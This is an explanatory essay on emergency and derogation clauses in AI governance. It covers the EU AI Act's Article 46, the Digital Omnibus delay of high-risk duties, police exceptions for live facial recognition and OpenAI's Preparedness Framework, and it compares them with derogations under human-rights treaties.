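# Emergency and deviation clauses in AI laws and frontier developers' safety frameworks

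## What emergency clauses are and how to tell when one has become permanent

An emergency clause is a provision in a law or policy that lets someone relax a rule when a stated urgent situation arises. Constitutions and human-rights treaties have long had such clauses, and the newer rules on artificial intelligence (AI) have them too.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, contains one example of an emergency clause. The Act requires the makers of certain AI systems to show that a system meets safety requirements before anyone sells or uses it. Under *Article 46*, a national regulator may allow a particular system into use before that check is finished, for a limited period and for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life.

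Companies write such clauses as well. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company not to release highly capable models until it has built adequate safeguards. But one clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements, subject to conditions, if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system with weaker protections. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

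Each clause describes a departure from a rule that otherwise applies. It can be hard to tell a temporary exception from one that leaves the rule written down but no longer followed.

### Frameworks, thresholds and conformity assessment

OpenAI's document is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities are dangerous and which safeguards they require. Such policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses two. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. A model reaches "Critical" when it opens a new kind of route to such harm. OpenAI must then have safeguards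 in place during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so.

The people who apply these thresholds work for OpenAI. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

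The EU AI Act, by contrast, attaches duties mainly to uses. AI systems in uses the Act lists, such as policing or medical devices, count as high-risk and must meet requirements including risk management, accuracy and human oversight. Conformity assessment is the check, before sale or use, that a system meets these requirements. The provider carries out the check for some systems, and an outside body does so for others. Because the check is separate from the requirements, a clause that postpones it may leave the requirements in force.

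### Four ways a rule can bend

A derogation is a permitted departure from a rule that otherwise still applies, usually limited in time and subject to conditions. Article 46 is a derogation because the conformity assessment has to continue while the system is in use. The term comes from treaty law, where it has a fairly exact meaning. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) is the main guide to derogation under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a 1966 UN treaty. In the Committee's reading, a state that validly derogates from a provision must still justify each specific measure it takes, so no provision ever becomes "entirely inapplicable" to the state's behaviour.

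An exclusion places an activity outside a law, so that none of the law's conditions apply to it. The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Nobody has to declare an emergency or give reasons for the exclusion to apply, and it does not expire. Any dispute is about whether a given system falls outside the law and who decides that.

A waiver is an official's decision to release a particular body or project from a requirement. In 2025, the White House budget office allowed a federal agency's chief AI officer to waive minimum safeguards for a specific high-impact use of AI. Waivers and derogations overlap, since Article 46 also depends on an official's decision about one system. The practical difference is that a derogation clause normally sets the grounds and limits in advance, while a power to waive can leave much of that to the official.

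Finally, the rule-maker can amend the rule itself, which requires no emergency. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were to begin applying in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as policing and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment postponed the duties for whole classes of systems, whereas the Act's emergency clause, Article 46, relaxes them for one system at a time. Article 46 has little to relax until the new dates.

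The EU's amendment went through the European Parliament and the Council, with published reasons, but a company can revise its own framework without anyone else's consent. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) called the framework "a living document". On 18 August 2026, eleven days after determining that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of OpenAI's main security document. OpenAI presented the change as a tightening, and there is evidence for that, since it had paused one type of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. But a company can also use the power to amend to loosen its framework, and the conditions in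 an emergency clause are a weaker constraint when the party they bind can rewrite them.

### The case for an exit and the case against

The usual argument for emergency clauses is that people write rules before they know which crises will come, and a safeguard that is sensible in ordinary times may do harm in a flood or an epidemic. If the rule allows no exceptions, officials must either obey it despite serious harm or break it.

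Niccolò Machiavelli argued for emergency powers in the *Discourses on Livy*, written in the 1510s, where he defended the Roman dictatorship, an emergency office that lasted six months at most. He argued that a republic without such an office will, in a grave crisis, either keep its laws and fall or break them to survive. He thought breaking them was dangerous even when it does good, because people who get used to breaking the law for good ends will later accept the same excuse for bad ones. A rule that visibly causes harm in one emergency also gives its opponents a reason to repeal it entirely. An emergency clause makes departures from the rule lawful and lets drafters attach conditions to them and require a record.

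This argument supports an exit from a rule only where the rule's ordinary flexibility is not enough, and many rules are already flexible. The ICCPR, for example, lets states restrict freedom of movement and assembly in normal times when they have good reason. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that these ordinary restrictions are generally enough even in a natural catastrophe or a violent mass demonstration, so a state facing one usually has no need to derogate from those freedoms.

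The best-known argument on the other side comes from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party. His *Political Theology* (1922) opens with "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." Schmitt argued, roughly, that no legal text can list in advance every extreme emergency or everything it will require, so someone must judge both whether an emergency exists and what to do about it. Whoever makes that judgement can suspend the rules, so the rules bind only for as long as that person lets them. Schmitt meant this partly as a case for strong executive power, but many later lawyers have read it as a warning.

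Schmitt and the defenders of emergency clauses both assume that nobody can foresee every crisis. The less foreseeable the crisis, the vaguer the clause's trigger has to be, and a vaguer trigger gives more power to whoever applies it. Better drafting can reduce this tension but probably cannot remove it.

Schmitt's argument is weakest where it assumes that one party must hold the whole judgement. In Rome a consul named the dictator, who could not appoint himself. *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), by the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter, holds that emergency government is legitimate only if those who will hold the emergency powers never make the decision to begin it. Schmitt could reply that in a deep enough crisis someone must still make the final decision. That may be true of a state fighting for its existence, but it is much less true of a market regulator, whose decisions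 a court or a legislature can overturn. A developer's voluntary framework is closer to what Schmitt describes, because the same company writes the rule, declares the exception and judges whether the exception was justified.

### How human-rights treaties contain the problem

This problem was severe for treaty drafters after the Second World War, because the governments they wanted to bind were the same ones that would declare emergencies. The drafters let states depart from some obligations but set conditions for doing so.

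Under Article 4 of the ICCPR, a state may derogate only in a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", and only after it has officially proclaimed a state of emergency. Not every disturbance or catastrophe qualifies, and in the UN Human Rights Committee's view even an armed conflict qualifies only if and to the extent that it threatens the nation's life. Each measure must go no further than the situation strictly requires in how long it lasts, where it applies and what it covers. The measures may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion, or breach the state's other duties under international law.

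Article 4 lists seven provisions that no state may suspend even in an emergency, among them the right to life, the ban on torture and the freedom of thought and religion. According to the Committee, some of these rights are so basic that international law forbids any departure from them, and others are listed because suspending them could never help. No emergency makes it necessary, for example, to jail people for failing to fulfil a contract. The Committee also said that states may not suspend certain procedures, including an effective remedy for violations and a detainee's right to have a court rule on the detention. Nobody could enforce the remaining protections without these procedures.

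A derogating state must also immediately tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has departed from and why. It must notify them again if it extends the emergency and when it ends the derogation. But the Committee recorded that some states had failed to notify at all, that many notices were very brief, and that it had sometimes learned of a state of emergency only by chance, while examining a routine report.

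Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights (1950) is similar. It applies only in a war or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation, limits measures to what the situation strictly requires, and protects a shorter list of rights from suspension. States must report their measures to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, and report again when the measures have ended.

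The treaties differ more in how derogations are reviewed. Under both, a state can derogate without anyone's prior approval. The UN committee examines the decision afterwards and can criticise it, while the European Court of Human Rights can give a binding judgment. In 1969 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before the Court did, rejected the Greek military government's claim that an emergency existed. Such rejections have been rare. European judges have usually deferred to governments on whether an emergency exists and examined their response more closely. In *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), the Court accepted that Britain faced an emergency after the attacks of 11 September 2001 but ruled against its detention of foreign terrorism suspects without trial, because it was disproportionate and discriminated unjustifiably against foreigners.

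The UN committee holds that derogations must be temporary. In the same judgment, however, the European Court observed that its case law had never expressly required the emergency to be temporary, and that emergencies in Northern Ireland had lasted for many years. A strict trigger and a court with binding powers did not by themselves set an end date.

### Six questions, and what makes a standing route

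The treaty model suggests six questions that one can put to any emergency clause, whether a parliament or a company wrote it.

1. What triggers the clause? A specific event that outsiders can verify is a narrower trigger than a general condition such as "security" or "competition". A condition that is nearly always present hardly limits the clause at all.
2. Who decides that the trigger has occurred? The answer may be the party under the rule, a separate authority, or a court.
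3. Does approval come before or after the departure? Approval afterwards allows speed, but the reviewer then faces an accomplished fact, so it matters whether a refusal has consequences.
4. When does the departure end? It may end on a fixed date, when the trigger disappears, or never. If it can be renewed, the important point is who renews it.
5. Which protections remain while the clause is in use?
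6. Who is told, how soon, and in how much detail?

A standing route is a clause that lets the party a rule was meant to bind depart from it repeatedly or indefinitely on its own judgement alone. A departure that an independent court reviews and renews every year may last a decade without being a standing route, because the party does not decide alone. A clause that allows only one departure of thirty days is not a standing route either, even if the party alone decides when to use it. A party that must ask for advice but may ignore it still decides alone, so a duty to consult does not stop a clause from being a standing route.

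Whether an emergency clause has become permanent therefore depends mostly on who decides to depart from the normal rules, when they approve the departure, and when it ends. The trigger can decide a close case, since a clause that lapses "when the emergency is over" has no real end if the emergency is a lasting state of the world. The protections that remain mostly determine how much harm a permanent exception can do. Notice lets outsiders object but gives them no power to stop the departure.

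The test concerns what a clause permits, so a clause that nobody has used can still be a standing route. It also applies to exclusions and amendment powers, which are not emergency clauses in the narrow sense. An exclusion is permanent by design, and it becomes a standing route when the body that benefits from it also decides which of its own activities fall outside the law. A power to amend is a standing route when the party bound by a rule can change it alone. A developer that can rewrite its own framework therefore has a standing route, unless an outside law holds it to the earlier text. Postponing a duty on companies doesn't count when a legislature does it, even if the companies lobbied for the delay, because the legislature is not bound by that duty.

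## The EU AI Act: high-risk systems used before they are checked

When Article 46 allows a high-risk system into use before its conformity assessment is finished, how much protection people lose depends on what that assessment involves. For most systems, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside reviewer.

The European Commission's *Article 43*, an official guide to the provision on conformity assessment, sets out how high-risk systems are normally checked. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses under eight headings. For seven of them, including policing, education and essential services, the provider checks the system itself. The eighth is biometrics, which includes facial recognition. Providers of biometric systems may do their own checks only if they have followed official technical standards. Otherwise they must use a notified body, an organisation that a member state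 has approved to assess products. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the notified body is replaced by the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act and also grants derogations under Article 46.

The provider of a police tool that scores the risk of a crime would normally check its own tool, with no independent inspection. The Article 46 derogation therefore brings in a regulator who would otherwise have had no part in approving it.

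### Permission before use

The ordinary path under Article 46 begins with a "duly justified request" to the market surveillance authority. The article does not specify who may make the request, so presumably either the provider or the body that wants to use the system can. The authority may then allow a specific system to be sold or used, but only within its own country and only for exceptional reasons of public security, the protection of people's life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets. The article is meant to get innovative technology into use quickly when health, safety, the environment or society may depend on it, according to the recital included in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 46 Derogation from Conformity Assessment Procedure*.

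These grounds are broad. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021), a study of the Commission's first draft, called almost identical wording vague and suggested that the case law of the EU's Court of Justice could clarify it. In *Église de Scientologie* (2000), a case about foreign investment in France, the Court held that a government may invoke public security to depart from the EU's internal market rules only if there is a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, and not for purely economic ends. If the Court reads Article 46 the same way, a factory owner who would only lose money by waiting could not rely on the ground about industrial assets.

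The authority must also conclude that the system complies with the Act's substantive requirements, even though the conformity assessment meant to establish this has not finished. The Act does not specify what evidence is enough. The authority will probably have to work from the provider's incomplete documentation, and its conclusion will be provisional.

An authorisation lasts for "a limited period" while the assessment continues, and the provider must complete the assessment "without undue delay". The Act sets no maximum period and has no provision on renewal.

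### Use before permission

Police and civil protection authorities may also put a specific high-risk system into service without prior authorisation, provided that they request it during or after the use, without undue delay. No other body may do this, so a hospital or an electricity company would have to wait for authorisation.

The grounds are narrower too. The situation must be urgent for exceptional reasons of public security, or there must be a "specific, substantial and imminent threat" to someone's life or physical safety. Environmental damage and threats to industrial assets do not qualify by themselves. Either ground is enough, and the word "imminent" appears only in the second, so a police force that relies on public security has to show urgency but not an imminent danger to any particular person.

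If the regulator refuses, the authority must stop using the system immediately and discard all the results and outputs. A refusal therefore has some effect even after the use has ended, but discarding an output does not undo what people did because of it. One of the European Commission's examples of a high-risk police system is a tool that analyses police reports, victim statements and restraining orders to estimate the danger to a victim of domestic violence. After a refusal, the police would have to delete the tool's scores, but Article 46 does not specify what should happen to an arrest that officers made because of one.

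### Notice and objections

The regulator must inform the Commission and the other member states of any authorisation it issues, whether it was requested before or after use began. It need not inform them of a refusal or of a use still awaiting a decision. A police force could therefore repeatedly start using systems without authorisation and then be refused it, without Article 46 requiring anyone to tell the Commission.

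The notice may also leave out sensitive operational data about law enforcement, which the Act defines as data on preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes, if disclosing it could jeopardise criminal proceedings. Because the exception covers only this data, other governments would still learn that the police had received permission, though perhaps not enough to judge whether the reasons were good.

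Member states and the Commission have 15 calendar days from receiving the notice to object. If none objects, the Act treats the authorisation as justified. If a state objects, or if the Commission thinks that the authorisation breaches EU law or that the regulator was wrong about compliance, the Commission must consult the state concerned and give the operators a chance to present their views. It then decides whether the authorisation is justified. If it is not, the national regulator must withdraw it.

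None of this applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Only the derogations in those rules are available for such products.

### A flood in January 2028

Suppose a river floods on 10 January 2028 and a regional civil protection authority starts using a system that ranks emergency calls and decides where to send rescue crews first. Annex III lists such systems as high-risk. The provider has not finished its conformity assessment, but people are in danger, so the authority uses the second path. Another member state later objects. The dates in the left-hand column are invented, and the right-hand column gives the Act's limit for each step.

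| Day | Event | Time limit in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (10 January) | The civil protection authority starts using the system | No prior permission needed |
| 3 (13 January) | It requests authorisation | "Without undue delay", no number of days |
| 14 (24 January) | The regulator grants the authorisation | None |
| 21 (31 January) | The Commission and other states receive notice | None |
| 31 (10 February) | Another state objects | 15 calendar days from receipt, here 15 February |
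| 91 (10 April) | The Commission finds the authorisation unjustified | Consultations must start "without delay"; none for the decision |
| 94 (13 April) | The regulator withdraws the authorisation | None |

The Act sets a limit in days only for objections. The authority would have had to switch the system off immediately and discard two weeks of outputs if the regulator had refused authorisation on day 14. If nobody had objected by 15 February, the authorisation would have lasted until the provider completed its assessment, for which the Act sets no date.

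In the version with an objection, the system runs for 94 days, probably long after the water has gone down. Article 46 does not suspend an authorisation while the Commission considers it. The authority must discard the system's outputs if authorisation is refused, but the article does not repeat this duty for a withdrawal, so the authority could apparently keep three months of results from a system that should not have had permission.

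The authority can keep using the system however long the regulator takes to answer, because only a refusal obliges it to stop.

### The Digital Omnibus

The flood example is set in 2028 because the high-risk duties do not apply yet, so no civil protection authority would need a derogation today. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties by 16 months for the uses in Annex III and by a year for AI in regulated products. It took effect six days before the first of the duties was due to apply.

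The European Commission had asked for a delay the previous November. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) argued that applying the rules before standards, regulators and assessment bodies were ready could raise costs for businesses and public authorities and slow innovation. The Commission estimated that the whole package, which contained many other changes, would save between €297 million and €433 million. It did no impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and saw no other options worth comparing.

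The law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that, under the Commission's version, the duties would have begun 6 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, or 12 months after for regulated products. The dates in December 2027 and August 2028 were only the latest possible start dates. The Parliament and the Council made them fixed start dates, which gave companies certainty and removed the Commission's power to decide when the duties would start. The duties can no longer begin early if the standards are ready early, unless the legislature amends the law again.

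The best-known objections came from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions. In a joint opinion on the proposal in January 2026, they supported simplification but insisted that it must not lower the protection of fundamental rights. According to Mondaq's *EDPB, EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation*, they accepted that there were objective reasons for a delay but were concerned about its effect on rights and legal certainty. They asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. Pingen reported in the legal journal eucrim that they were worried partly because the technology was changing quickly while the protections were delayed.

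The Commission had already answered this kind of objection in its proposal. It expected the amendments not to change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because they altered neither which systems the Act covers nor the requirements for them. The text of the requirements is indeed unchanged, but the Commission's answer leaves out the people whom a system affects before it is checked.

The practical case for delay is strongest for biometric systems. Without official standards their providers must use a notified body, and the notified bodies were late as well, so some providers might have had no lawful way to sell their products. Article 46 could not have solved this, because it works one system at a time. The case is weaker for the other seven headings, where providers check their own systems and standards make it easier to show compliance but are not compulsory. Lawmakers postponed the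 requirements for all high-risk systems. They could have postponed the duties for biometrics and kept at least some of the others on time, which is close to what the data protection bodies suggested.

### The difference between waiting and derogating

The high-risk requirements still apply under an Article 46 derogation. A regulator has to conclude that the system meets them, the provider has to finish the assessment, and other governments can object. During the postponement, neither the requirements nor these safeguards apply. A region that starts using an unassessed system to rank emergency calls in 2026 therefore faces fewer constraints than it would if it used a derogation during a flood in 2028. Other laws, including data protection law, still apply during the postponement, as do the Act's outright bans on certain practices.

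The postponement also leaves more systems exempt after it ends. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems that were already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados pointed out in its *Opinion on the Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* that moving the start date would extend this exemption. The exemption now covers another 16 months of products under Annex III. The final regulation also made clear that if a provider lawfully sells a single unit before the deadline, it can go on selling others of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same.

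Public authorities benefit less from this, because systems intended for their use must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Still, if the region in the example had begun using its system in November 2027, it would not have needed to rely on Article 46 in January. A private company that began using a recruitment system in the same month would have no fixed deadline for compliance.

### Article 46 since the amendment

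Article 46 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus left its wording unchanged and amended nothing between Article 43, on conformity assessment, and Article 50, on transparency. It postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems and the duties of the companies that make and use them, but not Article 46.

The delay probably explains why there are no known cases. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a summer 2026 review by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, records no authorisation under Article 46. It also found that, a year after the deadline, several member states had yet to appoint authorities to supervise certain AI systems. These gaps matter for the clause's future use because an emergency request needs a regulator to receive it.

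The amendment does not make clear who should grant the derogation for many of the systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the kind of model behind a chatbot. It gave the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, exclusive power to supervise these systems, but Article 46 still refers to a market surveillance authority acting within its own member state. If the AI Office grants the derogation, the Commission will have to review a decision by one of its own departments. If a national regulator grants it, that regulator will be approving a system that it does not otherwise supervise.

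### The six questions

Article 46 does well on the question of who decides. Police forces and companies can ask for a derogation, but a regulator grants it and the Commission can have it withdrawn. For police systems, the Act requires the regulator to be a data protection authority or a body with the same guarantees of independence. The trigger is less satisfactory, because an outsider cannot verify whether there are "exceptional reasons of public security", and much will depend on how strictly regulators and courts read that phrase.

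The regulator must approve a system before use on the ordinary path, but can do so afterwards on the urgent one. If it then refuses, the user must stop using the system and discard its outputs. The substantive requirements apply on both paths, though on the urgent path nobody has to confirm that the system meets them until the regulator decides. Article 46 requires notice to other governments and the Commission, but not to the public or the people the system affected.

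The weak point of Article 46 is how its exemptions end. It sets no maximum length for an authorisation and no expiry for an unanswered request. Even so, the exemption is not permanent by design, because a police force that starts using a system on its own judgement must still ask the regulator for authorisation and stop if refused. It could become close to permanent in a country whose regulator is too short of staff to answer.

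The postponement is not a standing route either, because a legislature decided on it. The exemption for older products is one, but only for designs that reach the market before the deadline. A private provider with such a design needs nobody's permission to rely on the exemption, and can keep it indefinitely by leaving the design unchanged.

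## The EU AI Act: live facial recognition before a court agrees

Police who start using a high-risk system before a regulator approves it must request approval "without undue delay", a phrase that Article 46 does not define. For live facial recognition, they must request it within 24 hours. The rule is stricter because the Act bans police from using the technology in public places except for three purposes, and normally only after a court or another independent authority has agreed.

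### The ban and its exceptions

Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices, forbids "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. Such a system uses a camera to capture the faces of passers-by at a distance, without their active involvement, and compares them with a database.

The ban covers the police and anyone acting on their behalf. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) give the example of a shopping mall that scans faces to find shoplifters. The mall breaks the ban if the police asked it to do this, but not if it does so for its own purposes, though data protection law may still forbid it. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The ban does not cover recorded footage, and the Act excludes systems used exclusively for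 national security.

Police may use live identification where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
- to locate or identify someone suspected of one of 16 listed crimes, such as murder, rape or drug trafficking, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

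The terrorism ground is the loosest of these, since a foreseeable attack need not be imminent and some countries keep their terrorism alert raised for years. The Commission tries to tighten it in its guidelines, which require a threat of an actual attack, based on concrete circumstances, and treat the national alert level as a separate matter.

The guidelines also limit searches for suspects. Police may scan the people entering a festival for one wanted drug trafficker if they have a photograph and reason to believe the trafficker will be there, but they may not scan everyone against a list of wanted people in the hope of finding some of them.

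### What the police need first

Police can rely on the exceptions only if their member state has passed a law that allows live identification for some or all of the three purposes. The state must notify the Commission of that law within 30 days. In a state without such a law, every police use has been illegal since 2 February 2025.

The police force must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, which describes the system, the people it will affect and the risks to them. The force writes the assessment once, in general terms, before it first uses the system. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's general rules on these assessments but left the conditions in Article 5 unchanged, so the duty presumably still applies to live identification. The force must also register the system in a section of an EU database that is closed to the public.

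Finally, a court or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use. It must be satisfied, on objective evidence, that the search is necessary and proportionate, and limited to the time, area and people strictly necessary. According to the guidelines, the Court of Justice's case law implies that a prosecutor who supervises the investigation is not independent enough to give this authorisation. Police need authorisation to search for someone, but not to install cameras capable of live facial recognition.

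Even with authorisation, police may not make a decision with adverse legal effects for someone, such as an arrest, based solely on a match from the system. The Act also requires two trained people to confirm each match, unless this would be disproportionate under national or EU law. The two-person check is one of the postponed high-risk requirements, so it does not apply yet.

### The urgency procedure

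In an emergency, police may begin using live facial recognition without authorisation. The European Commission's official copy of *Recital 35*, part of the Act's explanatory text, limits urgency to situations that make it "effectively and objectively impossible" to obtain authorisation first. Police must keep the use to the absolute minimum necessary. They may also postpone registering the system, but Article 5 still requires an impact assessment and a national law permitting the use, however urgent the case.

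The police must then request authorisation without undue delay and within 24 hours, explaining why they could not ask earlier. The Commission interprets this period as starting when the cameras are on and the system makes its first comparison. It also says the police should give the system's logs to the authority so that the authority can check the timing.

If the authority refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete all the data, results and outputs. This includes images of passers-by and any list of faces the police compiled for the search. They may keep material they hold lawfully for another reason, such as an existing custody database. If they challenge the refusal, the guidelines allow a trustee to hold the data, where the police normally cannot access it, until a final decision.

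The Act sets no time limit for the authority's decision, though under the guidelines national law may set one. As with Article 46, only a refusal explicitly obliges the police to stop. The use must remain strictly necessary, so police who keep scanning after the danger has passed break the ban even if the authority has not answered their request. But until it answers, the police themselves judge whether the danger has passed.

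### A weekend at the station

Suppose a man seriously injures someone with a knife on a Friday evening, in a country whose law allows police to search for suspects with live facial recognition in such cases. The police have his photograph and think he will leave by train. At 20:00 they switch it on at the main station without asking a judge.

The police have until 20:00 on Saturday to request authorisation, and they file at 19:00. The court does not deal with these requests at weekends. On Monday at 10:00 a judge refuses the request because a witness had told the police on Friday that the man had left by car, so they had no reason to expect him at the station.

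By then the system has run for 62 hours, 39 of them after the police filed their request. They filed in time to meet the only deadline that the Act sets in hours. If 40,000 people pass through the station each day, the system has made about 100,000 scans to look for one man.

The police must now switch the system off and delete the scans, but they can keep the photograph if it came from an earlier arrest. If officers stopped and searched a passenger on Saturday after a false match, deleting the match could remove evidence that the passenger would need for a complaint. National law determines whether a court may use anything the officers found.

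An enabling law could limit the wait, as German law already does for phone tapping. A prosecutor may order a tap in an emergency, but the order lapses unless a court confirms it within three working days. The judge here answered on the first working day, so a similar rule would not have helped the passengers, who would have needed a judge on duty at the weekend.

### Searches of recorded footage

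The rules are looser when police run facial recognition on recorded footage. The European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces the Act's duties for users of high-risk systems. Under its tenth paragraph, police searching for a suspect or a convicted person must request authorisation before using the system or within 48 hours. They can use it before making the request without showing urgency. The offence can be any crime, and the deciding authority need not be independent, although a court must be able to review its decision.

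Police do not need authorisation for an "initial identification", which means putting a name to a possible suspect when objective and verifiable facts tie that person directly to the crime. For example, if a camera records a robbery and the police do not know the robber, they can run the face through a database. They need authorisation if they already have a suspect and want to search other footage for that person.

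The Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one, criminal proceedings or a specific missing person. If authorisation is refused, the police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. They must also record each use in the police file and report annually to the national regulator and data protection authority.

The European Union postponed these duties with the other high-risk rules, so the 48-hour limit will start in December 2027, or as late as August 2030 for systems that police already use. Until then, national law limits searches of recorded footage, as does data protection law, which allows police to process biometric data only when strictly necessary.

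The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that police cannot escape the ban on live identification by adding a minor delay. A search counts as recorded only after a "significant" delay, which the Act does not define in minutes.

### National laws and reports so far

It is hard to tell which countries have passed enabling laws. The Commission promised to publish them on a website, but the Future of Privacy Forum named no country with such a law in its April 2026 review. At least one region has passed one. The German state of Hesse amended its police law in December 2024 to allow live facial recognition, and police in Frankfurt began using it around the main railway station in 2025. France's temporary law on AI video surveillance, passed for the 2024 Olympics, does not count because it ruled out facial recognition.

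Case law is no clearer. In *Real-life application of AI Actu in practice*, the Czech lawyer Ondřej Preuss (2026) described a first decision on biometric identification that relied on Recital 35, but did not name the court or the case. Preuss also wrote that the recital sets a general test of the effect on people's rights, but it mainly concerns authorisation and urgency. The account is too vague to show how a court would treat an emergency request.

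Annual reports should eventually provide better evidence. The police must notify two national authorities of every live use. Each year, these authorities report to the Commission, including the number and outcomes of requests decided by courts and other authorities, and the Commission publishes a summary. It does not appear to have published one yet. In 2026 it reviewed the Act's bans in general, in a report available from the Council of the European Union, but cautioned that little time had passed and that member states were still designating their authorities.

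### Hungary's law on banned assemblies

The main dispute so far is over a Hungarian law that does not rely on the urgency procedure. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned assemblies that breach a prohibition on "depicting or promoting homosexuality", which in effect outlawed the Budapest Pride march. It also made taking part in a banned assembly a petty offence. According to a legal analysis published by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, parliament passed the amendments within 24 hours and without public debate.

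The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights organisation, objected that the police could now use facial recognition to identify people suspected of any petty offence. The government rejected the criticism. Its minister for EU affairs said, "There is no such thing in Hungary as a Pride ban," according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*.

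AlgorithmWatch (2025), a research and campaign group, argued before the June march that police would break EU law by using facial recognition there. A Commission spokesperson said more cautiously that its legality under the AI Act would depend on whether the police used it live or on recordings.

Live use would almost certainly be illegal, because petty offences are not on the Act's list of serious crimes. Hungary's best defence might be that the ban concerns criminal law, while a petty offence is only an administrative matter. The Commission rejects that kind of argument in its guidelines when discussing another ban in Article 5. EU law determines what counts as a "criminal offence", and courts consider the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty as well as how national law classifies it.

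In one example in the guidelines, police use recorded footage to identify the organiser of an unannounced protest, comparing camera images with photographs from social media. The guidelines conclude that the AI Act does not prohibit this, but say it is doubtful that this use would be strictly necessary under data protection law. They cite *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), in which the European Court of Human Rights found the Russian authorities' use of facial recognition against a peaceful protester disproportionate. AlgorithmWatch may therefore be right that such use breaks EU law, but for recordings the argument has to rest on data protection and fundamental rights.

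The 48-hour rule may not help much once it applies, because police who put names to unknown marchers could call this "initial identification", which needs no authorisation.

ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (September 2025) reported that, ahead of a Pride march in Pécs, three rights groups had called for infringement proceedings against Hungary. By November, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee had told the United Nations that the authorities had banned events they considered LGBTQI-related.

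### The arguments over the exceptions

During negotiations, the European Parliament voted for a complete ban on live identification in public, while national governments wanted exceptions for the police. Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade off for prohibitions* describes one draft that gave police 48 hours to seek approval after the fact and covered suspects in crimes with a maximum sentence of at least five years. The final text shortened the deadline to 24 hours and lowered the five-year threshold to four.

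The police case is clearest in a kidnapping. If a kidnapper is driving a child across a city, live facial recognition may find the child before officers could finish watching the camera footage, and the child could die in the hour it takes to find a judge. This is a good argument for allowing live searches, but a weaker one for starting them without permission. According to the guidelines, some countries already accept requests online, and a judge on call at night could answer most of them quickly. The Act treats a case as urgent only when prior authorisation is impossible, so a country with judges reliably on call should rarely need the exception.

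In a 2021 joint opinion, the EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and the EDPS, called for a general ban. They argued that there would almost always be enough suspects at large to justify running the systems continuously. The final Act partly addresses this by requiring a specific target and separate authorisation for each search, a rule the Commission's festival example applies. This safeguard depends on judges refusing broad requests, and there are no published figures on whether they do. The two bodies also argued that identifying people later is not always less intrusive than identifying them live. The Act's looser rules on recorded footage do not address that objection.

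Rights groups worry about people who are not suspects. A search for one person scans everybody, and people who expect to be identified may stay away from a protest or a place of worship. Defenders of the exceptions can reply that each search has to be short, local and approved. But under the guidelines, police may also install cameras capable of live recognition outside places of worship and venues popular with LGBT+ people, as long as they do not use them for indiscriminate identification. Passers-by cannot tell whether such a camera is searching, so the legal limits may do little to reassure them. The Act lets member states adopt stricter rules, including a complete ban, and EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* points to this as a remedy.

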